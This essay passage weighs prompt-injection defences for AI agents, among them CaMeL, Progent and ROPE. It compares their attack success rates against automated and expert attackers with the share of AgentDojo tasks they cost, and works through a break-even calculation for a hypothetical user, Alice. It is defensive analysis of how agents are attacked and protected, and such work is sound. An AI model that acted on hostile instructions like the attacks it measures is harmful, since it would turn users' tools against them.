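Progent is worth using with GPT-4o-mini. With Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevents about one attack in 75 but loses 30 of every 100 tasks, which few companies would accept.

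A rough calculation makes the choice clearer. Let *u* be the drop in the share of tasks completed, *a* the drop in the attack success rate, and *q* the share of tasks in which the assistant meets an attack. If a successful attack does as much harm as *L* completed tasks do good, the restriction pays for itself when

*L* > *u* / (*q* × *a*).

Suppose one task in a thousand contains an attack (an invented figure). Progent on GPT-4o-mini is then worthwhile if a successful attack does more harm than losing about 78 completed tasks. For CaMeL on Haiku 4.5, the threshold is about 23,000 tasks. If each task saves Alice five minutes, 23,000 tasks save her about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of work. A leaked quotation might do that much harm to her company, but most successful attacks wouldn't.

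But this depends on the 1.8% rate, which came from a cheap automated attacker. The experts and programs in Zhang and colleagues' study broke the same model in 97.6% of cases. If CaMeL kept its rate of 0.5% against them, which nobody has tested, the threshold would fall to about 300 tasks, or 26 hours of Alice's time. Whether the restriction is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on who is likely to attack her. A company that receives only mass-produced fraud could reasonably rely on a good model. A company that negotiates contracts worth millions has more reason to use the restriction, because its suppliers may be willing to pay an expert to spend a few days on an attack.

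Restrictions can also reduce performance less when the model is better. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL scored only seven points below the undefended agent on AgentDojo, a far smaller drop than with the smaller models in the table. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash, also a capable model, fell from 89.5% to 38.6% under CaMeL.

Newer designs may reduce the loss of usefulness in another way. ROPE, from Ma and some of the same colleagues, checks whether the sensitive arguments of a tool call trace back to the user. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 59.6% of the AgentDojo tasks, and 4.4% of the adaptive attacks got through. On AgentDyn's harder tasks, ROPE was the only effective defence that didn't sacrifice much usefulness. Its own developers ran these tests, so an independent team still needs to repeat them.

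All these comparisons apply one defence to every task, which exaggerates what Alice would lose. She loses nothing if the assistant has no tools when she wants only a summary, and checking new bank details by phone affects only a handful of payments a year. She would lose the most from restrictions on open-ended requests. For those, her company could use a strong model with few limits for private tasks and calendar entries, and keep the strict rules for email sent outside the company.
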